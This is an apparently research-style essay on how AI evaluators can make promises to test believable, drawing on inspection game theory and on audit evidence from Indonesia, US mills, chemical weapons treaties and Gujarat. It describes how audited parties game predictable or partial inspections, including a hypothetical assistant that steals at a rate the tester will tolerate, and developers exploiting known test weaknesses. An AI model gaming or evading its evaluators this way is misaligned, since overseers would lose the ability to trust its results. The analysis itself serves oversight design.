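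Separating the party that schedules inspections from the one that carries them out differs from handing the whole job to an outside firm, which would face the same temptation as the original inspector. Even with separate roles, the arrangement works only if the inspector follows the scheduler's orders. Agarwal and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that a separately rewarded supervisor can restore commitment but also creates room for collusion. A scheduler that pays nothing for inspections might also order too many, although for AI at present that seems the smaller risk.

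A promise to inspect at random is hard to check. If Alice says that she tests just over 5/6 of the time and then doesn't test Bobble, nobody can tell whether the wheel came up that way or she never spun it. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, where inspections go on indefinitely, an inspector that can commit to random visits spends strictly less than one that has to rely on predictable ones. But if the company cannot detect a departure from the promised odds, the inspector gains nothing from randomising.

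Random selection can also go wrong without any bad intentions. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) quotes a security director whose staff were supposed to pick lanes at random for extra screening, but more often took the lanes in turn. Another director tried choosing people at fixed intervals and found that this seemed to cause unintentional profiling. The study found that experts used "randomization" to mean several things, including spur-of-the-moment choices by security staff. A developer might be able to predict such choices, and outsiders could not check them.

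A public draw solves most of this. Alice could announce that she will test the assistant if a two-digit number from next Saturday's state lottery is from 00 to 83. That gives a rate of 84%, which is just enough, and anyone can check the number afterwards. Bobble has to deliver the finished assistant before the draw, because if it already knew the result, it could choose which assistant to deliver based on it.

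The evaluator can also commit to a rule that adjusts the rate of inspection to the company's behaviour. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) compares audits on fixed dates, audits drawn from a distribution the auditor has committed to, and a published rule under which suspicious behaviour leads to more audits. With a published rule, outsiders can check each audit decision against the company's record. The benchmark doesn't model what each side gains or loses, so it can't show which kind of commitment an auditor should prefer.

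An inspector that oversees many companies does not need a lottery that outsiders trust to make its inspection rate believable. Achim and Knoepfle suggest that it inspect a fixed share of the companies and publish the results, so that anyone can count the inspections. The US Environmental Protection Agency's public database listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the year to April 2021, and the American board that oversees company auditors publishes roughly 100 to 300 inspection reports a year.

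Counting works less well for frontier AI because there are so few developers. If an evaluator promised to test each of six developers with probability 5/6, it would test four or fewer about 26% of the time by chance, so a low count would be weak evidence of a broken promise. It would do better to promise to test exactly five of the six and choose the exempt one by public lot. Each developer would still have a 5/6 chance of being tested, and a missing test would be obvious. All six would have to submit their models before the draw, or the last to submit could work out whether the exemption had already been used.

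### Tests that miss violations

The example so far assumes that a test always catches a dishonest assistant. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) sets out a more general inspection game in which an inspection catches a violation only with some probability, λ. If Alice's test can also miss violations but never accuses an honest assistant, Bobble expects to earn 150 × (1 − λ*t*) by defecting. Bobble cooperates only if λ*t* is above 5/6, so Alice has to test more often to make up for the misses.

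| Chance that a test catches a theft | Testing rate needed, no fine | Testing rate needed, fine of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | over 83% | over 50% |
| 90% | over 93% | over 56% |
| 80% | no rate is enough | over 63% |
| 60% | no rate is enough | over 83% |

Without a fine, a test that misses more than one theft in six cannot deter Bobble from stealing, even if Alice uses it every time. With a fine, a weaker test can be enough. This matters for AI because nobody knows how often current evaluations miss a dangerous ability, and a developer that has studied the test may know its weak points better than the evaluator does.

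An auditor who can examine only part of a system is even less likely to find a fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 safeguards and spots a fault in a checked safeguard 80% of the time. The chance of finding a given fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one audit and 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%, over three annual audits.

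This calculation is a little optimistic because it treats the three audits as independent. If the auditor misses a fault because the method cannot detect it, using the same method next year will not help. Three years is also a long time to leave a fault in an AI system that many people use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends improving detection and checking the riskiest safeguards first, ahead of hiring more auditors. Both measures would also help in the first year.

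### Announced audits in Indonesian villages

The best evidence that a believable promise to inspect changes behaviour comes from road building. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with a grant from a national programme funded by a World Bank loan. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's usual annual budget. Officials could steal from it by billing for materials that never arrived or wages that nobody received.

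The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects. Olken chose 283 villages at random, by subdistrict, and told them that the agency would certainly audit theirs. They learned this after winning funding and settling the design, but before buying materials or starting work. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

Olken took care to make the promise believable. About two months after the announcement, the agency confirmed it by letter. During construction, auditors visited one randomly chosen village in each subdistrict, mainly to show that the threat was real. The agency then wrote again to say that it would audit every village in the group once the work was finished, and it did.

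To measure theft, a separate team of engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also surveyed local prices and wages. Olken had four short test roads built to measure how much material is normally lost when nobody steals. The missing money was the difference between what a village said it had spent and what the engineers estimated the road had cost.

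In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit for certain. If the audits had no effect, a difference this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. When Olken included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, the drop was 9.1 percentage points and the statistical evidence was stronger. One method of comparing similar areas gave a drop of 4.8 points for the roads alone, partly because it left out some villages. Olken's overall estimate is a drop of about eight points, or roughly 30% of the missing money.

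The villages that had an early visit did no better than those that only expected a later one. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, so the improvement seems to have come from the expectation of an audit rather than from any corrections the auditors ordered.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that were sure to be audited. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural faults, such as incomplete receipts or a badly run tender, which would not prove theft in court. Prosecutions of village officials were rare in any case. The audits had their largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years, and Olken estimates that the missing share there would fall to about 6%. The certainty of an audit seems to have deterred people mainly when a bad result would have consequences for them.

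Some officials also benefited by giving more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. An AI developer that knows exactly what an evaluator will examine could similarly take its shortcuts in other areas instead.

The experiment compared a 4% chance of an audit with near certainty, so it doesn't show what a rate of 50% would have done. Olken also didn't test a less believable version of the same promise in other villages, so we don't know how much the letters and early visits added. The experiment does show that an announced inspection can reduce cheating even where corruption is common and punishment is weak.

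### When the ability to test does harm

A binding promise to test is useful only if testing improves the outcome. In some games, testing makes one or both sides worse off.

The clearest cases are zero-sum games, in which one side can gain only at the other's expense. In a 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which two players each pick a number. The second player pays the first if the numbers match and wins the same amount if they don't. If the second player is a program that the first can run in advance, the first wins every time. They prove that in any zero-sum game, the ability to test can never help the player being tested. A developer that regards the evaluator as a rival therefore has good reason to refuse access.

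A free test can even hurt the person who uses it. In a story that fits one of the 2023 paper's examples, a shopper can haggle or accept the asking price, and a seller uses a program that either gives way or refuses all discounts. Whatever the shopper does, the seller earns less by refusing, so if the shopper can't see the program, the seller makes it give way. The shopper then haggles and earns 2, and the seller earns 1. But if the shopper can inspect the program first, the seller can use it to commit to refusing discounts, and does so. The shopper sees that haggling is pointless and accepts the asking price, so the shopper earns 1 and the seller earns 2.

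Both sides can lose if cooperation depends on keeping something private, as with the start-up partner whose password the other partner could discover. In some other games, the two sides do business only if a test costs enough to limit testing but not so much that it prevents testing altogether. The deal is unfair to the tester if the tester never looks and unfair to the other side if the tester always looks, and either side can walk away.

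*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines a different problem, which arises when the AI system behaves randomly and the test reveals only how likely each action is. In the running example, Bobble could supply an assistant that steals 1% of the time. Alice would see this in the test and hire it anyway, because she would still come out well ahead on average. Bobble can therefore raise the rate of theft to just under 20%, since she would refuse only at 20%. Bobble would then earn about 50 on average, twice what it makes by being honest, and Alice would earn almost nothing, even before paying for the test.

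If Alice committed to testing every time, she would lose nearly 7, which is worse than having no deal. If she is free to choose, she has no reason to test, and there is again no deal. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of test fails to make both sides better off in a broad class of games where the AI system can respond to the tester's choice. To make a deal possible, Alice would also have to commit to turning down any assistant that might steal, even one she would rather hire.

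Alice may not need this second promise if she can trust Bobble partially. In another example from the 2024 paper, full trust earns each side 20 if the AI system is honest, but Alice loses 100 if it isn't. A more cautious arrangement earns each side 10 and limits her possible loss to 25. If the system is honest less than about 88% of the time, Alice switches to the cautious arrangement, which is worse for the system's owner. The owner therefore has a reason not to let honesty fall below about 88%. At that level, full trust still earns Alice nearly 6 on average, which is enough to cover a test that costs 2.

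When privacy matters, a test that reveals only the probabilities of a program's choices can be better than one that predicts them perfectly. If the start-up partner's program picks a random four-letter password, a perfect prediction reveals the password. A test that shows only how the program chooses leaves 456,976 possible passwords, so the partners can check each other's intentions and still keep the money safe.

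## How repeated dealings make inspection promises credible

If Alice expects to deal with Bobble again, she may not need a public lottery or a non-refundable payment to make her promise believable. Suppose Bobble releases a new assistant every year, and each year Alice decides whether to test it and whether to hire it. Skipping a test saves her $7,000 now, but Bobble may not believe her next year. Economists call it relational enforcement when only the value of future dealings keeps one side complying and the other inspecting.

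The strength of this incentive depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar due in the next round. It is below 1 because money can earn interest and because there may be no next round. If there is a 20% chance each round that the two sides part for some unrelated reason, and interest is negligible, δ is 0.8. A dollar in every later round is then worth 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … today, which totals δ/(1 − δ), or 4 dollars.

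### What Alice loses by skipping a test

Suppose Alice promises to test every assistant. As long as Bobble believes her, it is honest and she earns 18 a round. If she skips a test, she earns 25 in that round, a gain of 7. Suppose Bobble sees the skip and the two never do business again. She then loses 18 in every later round, so she keeps her word if

7 ≤ 18 × δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 7/25, or 0.28. She would test even if there were a 70% chance each year that Bobble was about to go out of business.

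Breaking up after a skipped check passes Selten's test for a believable threat. If Bobble expects Alice to walk away, it has nothing to gain from honesty, and if Alice expects Bobble to be dishonest, she should walk away. But Bobble loses 25 a round by punishing her this way, so it would be tempted to overlook a skipped check, and Alice might skip one because she expects that.

Bobble could respond more mildly by returning to the mixed equilibrium of the one-off deal, in which it occasionally steals. This costs Bobble nothing, since it earns 25 a round either way. Alice earns 16.25 instead of 18, so she loses only 1.75 a round, and the condition becomes

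7 ≤ 1.75 × δ/(1 − δ).

Now δ must be at least 7/8.75, or 0.8.

Bobble may also fail to notice. If it finds out about only one skip in ten, and then ends the relationship, a skip costs Alice an average of 1.8 in each later round. She keeps her word if

7 ≤ 0.1 × 18 × δ/(1 − δ),

so δ must be at least 7/8.8, which is again about 0.8. The table also shows what happens if skips are hard to notice and the response is mild. The last column ignores interest and counts the current round.

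| Bobble's response to a skipped test | Discount factor needed | Expected length of the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Always notices, ends the relationship | 0.28 | 1.4 rounds |
| Always notices, returns to the mixed equilibrium | 0.80 | 5 rounds |
| Notices one time in ten, ends the relationship | 0.80 | 4.9 rounds |
| Notices one time in ten, returns to the mixed equilibrium | 0.98 | 41 rounds |

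Repeated dealings can also keep Bobble honest without any tests. By stealing, Bobble would gain 125 at once but lose 25 in every later round, so it would stay honest if δ were at least 125/150, or 0.83. Alice's promise to test is therefore most useful in relationships too short to keep Bobble honest on their own. If skipping a test leads only to the mild response, she can keep her promise only when δ is at least 0.80, which is just below the level at which Bobble would be honest without tests.

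This comparison favors Bobble because Alice would notice an empty bank account. A customer might never learn that a developer had left out a safety measure, and then concern for its reputation would give the developer much less reason to be honest.

### Predictable and random inspections

When Alice could bind herself to a testing rate just over 5/6, she earned 19.17 a round. Her reputation alone can't get her this much, because Bobble can't check a wheel she spins in private. For her to be willing to test when the wheel lands on "test", every skipped test has to reduce her later earnings by as much as it saved her, even when the wheel landed on "don't test". These losses cancel her savings, so she averages at most 18 a round, the same as if she tested every time.

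Achim and Knoepfle prove a similar result in a richer model. A company can make a costly effort to comply with a rule. Occasionally a shock, such as a change in its product, leaves the company either compliant or noncompliant until the next shock. Making an effort when the shock arrives improves the odds of compliance but does not guarantee it. Only the company knows whether it is compliant. It reports to an inspector, who can pay to check the report and can impose fines, up to the point where the company would rather close down.

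In the equilibrium that is best for the inspector, a company that reports compliance pays no fines and is visited at fixed intervals. A company that admits a breach pays a lump sum and then a steady fine until it fixes the problem, and visits stop during that time. The lump sum grows as the next visit approaches, so a company pays less if it confesses early. Otherwise, it might hide a breach and hope to fix it before the inspector came. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly reduces penalties for companies that disclose violations early.

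The inspector always knows what it will find, because the company reports truthfully. It visits anyway because the company watches whether it does. If the inspector misses a visit, the company concludes that the inspector has stopped paying attention, and the company stops making an effort. This is worse for the inspector than continuing the visits.

Achim and Knoepfle begin with a case in which a regulator trusted manufacturers instead of overseeing them. From the early 2000s, the US Federal Aviation Administration saved money by letting manufacturers certify more of their own planes, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation largely blamed "grossly insufficient oversight".

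Predictable visits suit an inspector who isn't bound to inspect, because the company can tell at once if one is missed. But they are an expensive way to deter cheating, because a company that slips just after a visit has plenty of time to recover before the next one, while a random visit might come the next day.

Some made-up numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that compliance costs a company $1 million a year, that the interest rate is 10%, and that a company making a full effort comes out of 90% of shocks compliant. The most the inspector can make it lose is $30 million. The formulas in the paper then give these schedules:

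| Average time between shocks | Fixed visits, no binding promise | Random visits, binding promise |
|---|---|---|
| One year | every 28 months | one in 15 years on average |
| One month | every 4 months | one in 17 years on average |
| One week | every 30 days | one in 17 years on average |

The random visits can be so rare because the penalty is so large. With yearly shocks, a company that hides a breach saves about $1.2 million a year in fines but runs a 7% annual risk of losing a further $18 million, which roughly cancels out the gain.

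The table also shows why it matters how long the effects of effort last. A fixed visit deters slacking only if slacking today is likely to show when the inspector arrives. If the company's state changes every week, it can slack for months and make an effort just before the visit, so fixed visits have to be much closer together. As shocks become more frequent, the cost of fixed visits grows without limit, while the cost of random visits falls. When shocks are very rare, the company is hard to motivate under either system, because its effort makes little difference for a long time.

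Visits that the company cannot see are even less useful to an inspector who has not made a binding promise. In an earlier model by Ben-Porath and Kahneman, which Achim and Knoepfle discuss, some cheating has to continue because catching a cheat is the only proof that the inspector was looking. The cheating disappears only as both sides become extremely patient.

AI is probably closer to the bottom of the table than the top. Because models can change within weeks, a yearly test on a known date would show little about the rest of the year. An evaluator that depends on its reputation could run cheaper tests more often and look for lasting evidence, such as training records and incident logs, that a developer can't easily alter in the week before a test.

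### How long a penalty is remembered

An inspector's reputation also depends on what it does after finding a violation. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills reported their discharges of two common pollutants every month, and inspectors visited each mill about once a year, partly to check the reports. Nearly half of the mills exceeded their limits at least once, but regulators imposed only 24 fines in the nine years, averaging $48,000.

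Shimshack and Ward found that fining one mill cut the probability of a violation across the whole state by about 64% in the following year and about 27% the year after. Mills that had paid nothing improved almost as much as the one that paid the fine. Including the extra effect on the fined mill raised the first-year reduction only to 67%. They conclude that mills watch how the regulator treats their neighbours and revise their expectations of how it would treat them.

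Regulators also issued 44 formal orders and notices without a fine, and these had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an extra fine. Inspections may still be important, since every regulator in the study had a legal duty to inspect large mills at least once a year. The visits were also fairly predictable, because inspectors had to discuss their plans with the managers beforehand and a Supreme Court ruling prevented them from choosing mills purely at random.

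The estimates rest on a small number of fines by eight of the 23 authorities. The mills also supplied their own figures, so the fines might have led them to report fewer violations without committing fewer. Shimshack and Ward looked for signs of this and found none. For example, mills did not report significantly more violations when an inspector was present. In a simple comparison, violation rates were 62% lower in the years after a fine than in other years, which is close to their more elaborate estimate.

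*Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2015) suggests that a fine can keep deterring companies after the inspectors have moved on because starting and stopping inspections is costly. In the paper's model, a regulator meets a new company in each period. The regulator gains from catching offenders but has to pay to inspect, and companies know only about past convictions. If the regulator could start and stop inspecting for free, a conviction would have no effect on later offending.

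A regulator may have to hire staff or learn about an industry before it can inspect, and it may be slow to disband a team it has just built. A regulator that has just caught an offender is already set up to inspect, so it will stop only if it expects to find too few offenses, for too long, to justify continuing. In equilibrium, companies therefore stop offending for several periods after a conviction and then return to their usual rate. The more it costs to start or stop inspecting, the longer companies go without offending.

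Heavier penalties reduce offending at first, but the regulator then inspects less, as in the paradox of penalties. Fewer inspections lead to fewer convictions and so fewer quiet periods, and in the long run companies offend more often. Dilmé and Garrett warn that this result is sensitive to the details of the model. It also conflicts somewhat with the evidence from the paper mills, where larger fines were followed by fewer violations over the next two years.

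The example of the mills suggests that an AI evaluator could influence several developers by acting firmly against one. This may work best with developers that usually behave well. Shimshack and Ward (2019) found that an extra penalty for water pollution deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at companies that seldom offended. Threatening these companies took few resources because regulators rarely had to carry out the threat; the companies were not especially sensitive to punishment.

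The benefit may not extend to developers in other countries, however. *Environment Spillovers*, a study of manufacturers under the same water pollution law, reports that a penalty improved compliance at other plants under the same regulator but worsened it at plants in the same industry under a different regulator. It attributes the worsening to competition between the plants. If AI companies respond similarly, a strict evaluator in one country could make developers there more careful and foreign developers less careful.

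### Inspection rights that nobody uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, but by 2021 no member had ever used its right to request a challenge inspection. A member can request one if it suspects another of cheating, and the inspection can cover places outside the government-declared sites that inspectors visit routinely.

In the first five years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested a challenge inspection. In April 2018, a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people. Two years later, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory".

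The right to demand an inspection can be valuable even if it is never used. If everyone believes that a suspicious government will demand an inspection, nobody cheats and there is never a reason to demand one. But the right would also go unused if no government dared to use it. Some governments have made accusations and still not asked for an inspection, which suggests the second explanation.

A government that requests an inspection has to accuse another member openly, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The treaty is run largely through cooperation, and its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations institute for disarmament research, the OPCW treated many early failures to follow the treaty's administrative rules as problems that called for help, and avoided calling them non-compliance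 so as not to create political hostility. The OPCW also has less confrontational ways to investigate serious concerns, such as a fact-finding mission in Syria and a technical visit to Ukraine (OPCW, 2025).

The OPCW also has to stay ready for an inspection that may never come. Its members asked it in 2003 to maintain a high standard of readiness and report any problems, and its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) continues those reports. Readiness costs money, and in November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid its share. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that the organisation might have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

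A challenge inspection has no due date, so nobody can tell when one has been skipped. That makes it a poor way to build the kind of reputation Achim and Knoepfle describe. A government that wants a credible power to inspect AI developers at short notice could avoid this problem by using the power regularly. If it inspected one developer a year, chosen by public lottery, a visit would not amount to an accusation, and the inspectors would get practice.

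### Few releases and a possible last round

The interest rate matters less to AI evaluators than the chance that the relationship will end. With one major release a year and an interest rate of 10%, a discount factor of 0.8 requires an 88% chance that the evaluator will still be dealing with the developer a year later. A government institute may not be that sure of its budget, and a start-up evaluator may not be that sure it will survive. More frequent releases help a little, because the evaluator waits less time for the benefits of keeping its word.

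A known end date is more damaging. Suppose Alice and Bobble know they will deal with each other exactly five times. In the fifth round Alice has no future dealings to protect, so her promise to test for certain is no longer credible and she can expect 16.25 at best. If the only response to a skipped test is to return to the mixed equilibrium, the fifth round will go the same way whatever she does in the fourth. She therefore has no reason to keep her promise in the fourth round either, and the same reasoning applies to the third, second and first.

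If Bobble can respond by ending the relationship, the damage is confined to the last round. Alice then gains 7 by skipping the fourth test but loses 16.25 in the next round, so she keeps her promise as long as δ is at least 0.43. An evaluator whose mandate is about to expire might therefore be reliable almost to the end, if developers would really stop cooperating with one that neglected its work.

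The developer can face a last round of its own if one model is worth more to it than all its future dealings. Suppose δ is 0.9 and there are no tests. Bobble's honest income in later rounds is worth 25 × 9, or 225, so it would lose more than it gained by stealing 150. If an unusually capable assistant allowed it to steal 300, it would gain 275 by cheating, which is more than the 225 it would lose. In the same way, a developer that expects its next model to put it far ahead of its competitors may see little value in a reputation for cooperating with evaluators.

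### Users who check and users who trust

Ordinary users deal with AI developers far more often than evaluators do, and they can check developers' behaviour themselves. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a population of users and a population of developers who meet repeatedly. Each developer supplies either safe systems, which cost more to make, or unsafe ones. Some users always adopt a system, some never do, and the rest pay to check how the developer has behaved and stay away if it has behaved badly.

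In this model, trusting a developer means checking it less often. A trusting user might check every round until the developer has been safe three times in a row, then only a quarter of the time. Users and developers gradually copy the most successful members of their own group.

In one set of simulations, a user gains 4 from a safe system and the developer gains 4 from its adoption. Making the system safe lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, while the penalty for an unsafe system is only 0.1. When checking lowers the user's payoff very little, developers quickly become safe. When a check lowers it by 0.5, safety rises and falls in cycles, because users stop checking once most developers are safe, developers then become less safe, and users start checking again. When a check lowers it by 1, users at first trust developers without checking, developers take advantage of them, and most users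 eventually give up on AI.

Bashir and colleagues find that systems can stay safe and widely used if the penalty for unsafe systems exceeds the extra cost of safety and occasional checks aren't too expensive for users. Without such a penalty, users in the model's cycles run into the same problem as Alice. The model may overstate the value of reputation because its developers are either safe in every round or unsafe in every round, so they can't earn users' trust with several safe systems and then exploit it with an unsafe one.

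### Evaluators that need continued access

Alice wants to know about a theft because the savings are hers, but an evaluator that tests on the public's behalf may have more to lose by finding a problem than by missing it, because it relies on the developer for access to new models. Much of its standing and its most interesting work depend on that access.

Suppose this access is worth 18 a round to the evaluator and δ is 0.8, so future access is worth 72. If a damning report would certainly end the relationship, the evaluator needs a commitment power of 72 to publish it. If there is only a 10% chance that the developer would cut off access, the evaluator needs 7.2, slightly more than the commitment power Alice needs to pay for a test.

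Patience makes this problem worse. At a discount factor of 0.9, future access is worth 162, so the evaluator has more to lose both by neglecting its tests and by reporting a bad result. It is then more likely to carry out the tests, but it might choose an easier one or describe a serious fault in milder words. The developer doesn't have to threaten it, because the evaluator can work out which findings would be unwelcome.

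An evaluator may soften a report to keep its access to a developer's systems. The risk of losing the trust of governments and customers discourages this, but only if they can find out. If they would discover one softened report in ten, and the developer would certainly end access after an honest one, honesty would be in the evaluator's interest only if their trust were worth at least ten times as much to it as the access.

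An evaluator that works with many developers is in a stronger position. If its 72 came equally from six developers, it would lose only 12 when one left. The example of the paper mills suggests that the other five might also take its tests more seriously after seeing it stand firm. But there are few frontier developers, and they might instead prefer a more agreeable evaluator.

The developer will also be less willing to withdraw access if customers and governments can see it happen. An evaluator could publish its test dates in advance, as in the fixed schedules of Achim and Knoepfle, so that outsiders would notice a missed test. The evaluator would have to be free to explain why the test was missed, because otherwise outsiders couldn't tell whether the developer had refused access or the evaluator had skipped the test.

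## Third-party inspectors and how they are paid

An evaluator that would skip a test can leave the decision to someone who benefits from testing. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling gave the example of extortionists who use thugs to collect their money. A victim might expect the extortionist to hesitate to carry out a threat, but has less reason to expect that of a thug who enjoys violence.

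Hiring an outside inspector does not help if the inspector has the same incentives as Alice, so how the inspector is paid matters. Suppose Alice and the customers of other companies like Bobble form an association, which hires an inspector. The inspector decides in private whether to test each assistant and pays the $7,000 cost of each test. The association pays nothing for a clean result but pays a reward, *R*, for proof that an assistant would steal. Customers hire Bobble unless the inspector finds such proof.

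If Bobble defects with probability *q*, a test earns the inspector *qR* on average. The inspector is indifferent between testing and not testing when *qR* = 7, so in equilibrium Bobble defects with probability 7/*R*. Bobble's payoffs are the same as before, so the inspector still tests 5/6 of the time.

| Reward for finding a theft | Bobble defects | Inspector tests | Alice earns, after her share of the rewards |
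|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 5/6 of the time | 16.25 |
| 350 | 2% | 5/6 of the time | 18.33 |
| 700 | 1% | 5/6 of the time | 18.75 |

A reward of 100 changes nothing, because catching a theft was already worth 100 to Alice. As the reward grows, her earnings approach the 19.17 she could earn by committing to a testing rate just over 5/6. Alice could not afford a reward of 700 on her own, but the association would pay it in fewer than one dealing in a hundred.

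The association also has reasons to break the arrangement. When Bobble defects only 1% of the time, a test saves a customer 1 on average but costs the association 7 in expected rewards, so the association would gain by secretly telling the inspector not to test. It would also rather not pay the 700 once a theft is discovered. The arrangement is credible only if a court would enforce the inspector's contract or someone else already holds the money.

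The association could instead pay a flat fee of 8 for each completed test. This would keep Bobble honest, just as a refund of 8 to Alice would, and she would earn 17. But an inspector who expects to find nothing might take the fee without doing the work, so somebody would have to check the inspector.

*Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) models income tax audits by a government that can commit to the broad features of its audit policy but not to the details, because outsiders cannot verify how it divides the audit budget. If the government keeps control of the details, it usually does worse than one that could commit to everything. But it can do just as well by handing control to a manager whose pay depends, in a simple way, on overall audit performance. A ministry that tests AI models might have a similar problem, because it could more easily publish its total spending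 on tests than prove how thoroughly it had tested each model.

Paying inspectors for what they find can also lead them to inspect the wrong targets. Suppose a tax agency deters the most evasion by auditing every firm that reports a profit below some threshold. Firms that cheat will then report exactly the threshold, and the audits will find nothing. Auditors who earn a share of the evasion they uncover would stop checking the low reports and turn to firms at the threshold. Firms could then safely report less. Similarly, an AI evaluator paid for the problems it finds might drop the tests that every developer passes, even if developers pass them only because they expect to be tested.

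### Bribes and false alarms

Once the inspector has found a theft, Bobble earns 150 if the inspector keeps quiet and nothing otherwise, so it would pay up to 150 for silence. If the reward for reporting is 100, both would gain from a bribe of 125. If the reward is above 150, Bobble can't offer enough. *Optimal Performance Reward*, a study of how to pay tax inspectors, gives a similar condition: collusion stops if the reward the inspector would give up is larger than the penalty the taxpayer would avoid.

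Fines make bribery harder to prevent. If Bobble also faces a fine of 100, it would pay up to 250 for silence, so the inspector's reward has to rise too. Paying the reward out of the fine does not solve this, because Bobble would lose both the fine and the stolen money, while the inspector would receive at most the fine.

Another approach is to give inspectors a profitable job they would hate to lose. *Restricted competition as a reward for public service. The case of auditors* (1989) analyses a tax system in which the government limits competition among auditors, so that they earn unusually high profits, and revokes the licence of anyone caught helping a taxpayer to cheat. The government can then keep taxpayers honest with few audits. For example, if an inspector makes a profit of 150 a year and the discount factor is 0.8, the licence is worth 600 in future profits. The inspector would refuse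 a bribe of 150 if the chance of getting caught were above one in four.

A large reward for finding faults also gives inspectors a reason to invent them. If an inspector could collect 700 by falsely reporting an honest assistant, Bobble would have little to gain from being honest, and customers would lose a good product. The association could protect itself by paying only for faults that a second tester can reproduce. This would work well for a fault such as a model giving dangerous instructions in response to a particular request, but less well for a judgment that a company's managers neglect safety.

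### Shopping for a lenient auditor

In many industries, the company under inspection chooses and pays the inspector. Suppose Bobble hires the inspector and Alice sees only the report. A careful inspector charges 8, and a careless one charges 1 and passes everything. A dishonest Bobble hires the careless one, and even an honest Bobble might do so to save 7. Unless Alice can tell the two inspectors apart, she learns nothing from a clean report.

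*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a market much like this in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor had to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution and report to the state pollution board. The system had several safeguards on paper. For example, an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could ban auditors who filed false reports.

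Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The board considered the reports too unreliable to act on. Because the board did nothing with them, the industry went to court to have the audits abolished, but failed.

Credit ratings have a similar problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

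### Random assignment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants subject to these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system. The other half kept hiring their own auditors.

The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not refuse.
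- The auditor's fee came from a central fund. It was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These colleges never competed for the same audits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

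Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants outside the reform. For particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, auditors under the old system had reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit. The back-checks found that 59% were. Auditors had tended to report readings just below the limit, which made a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

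| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal, and the reform reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the reform, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from better auditors joining the scheme.

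The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary) lower at plants in the reform. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could not be distinguished from chance. A few extremely dirty plants outside the reform account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

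The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because mainly the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so these plants had the most to lose from an accurate report. The board had a record of acting on such evidence, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

The researchers introduced most of the reform as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. However, reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with the back-checks.

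The board approved a permanent version in 2012 but did not put it into practice until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the study. The rules now require random assignment, as J-PAL reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

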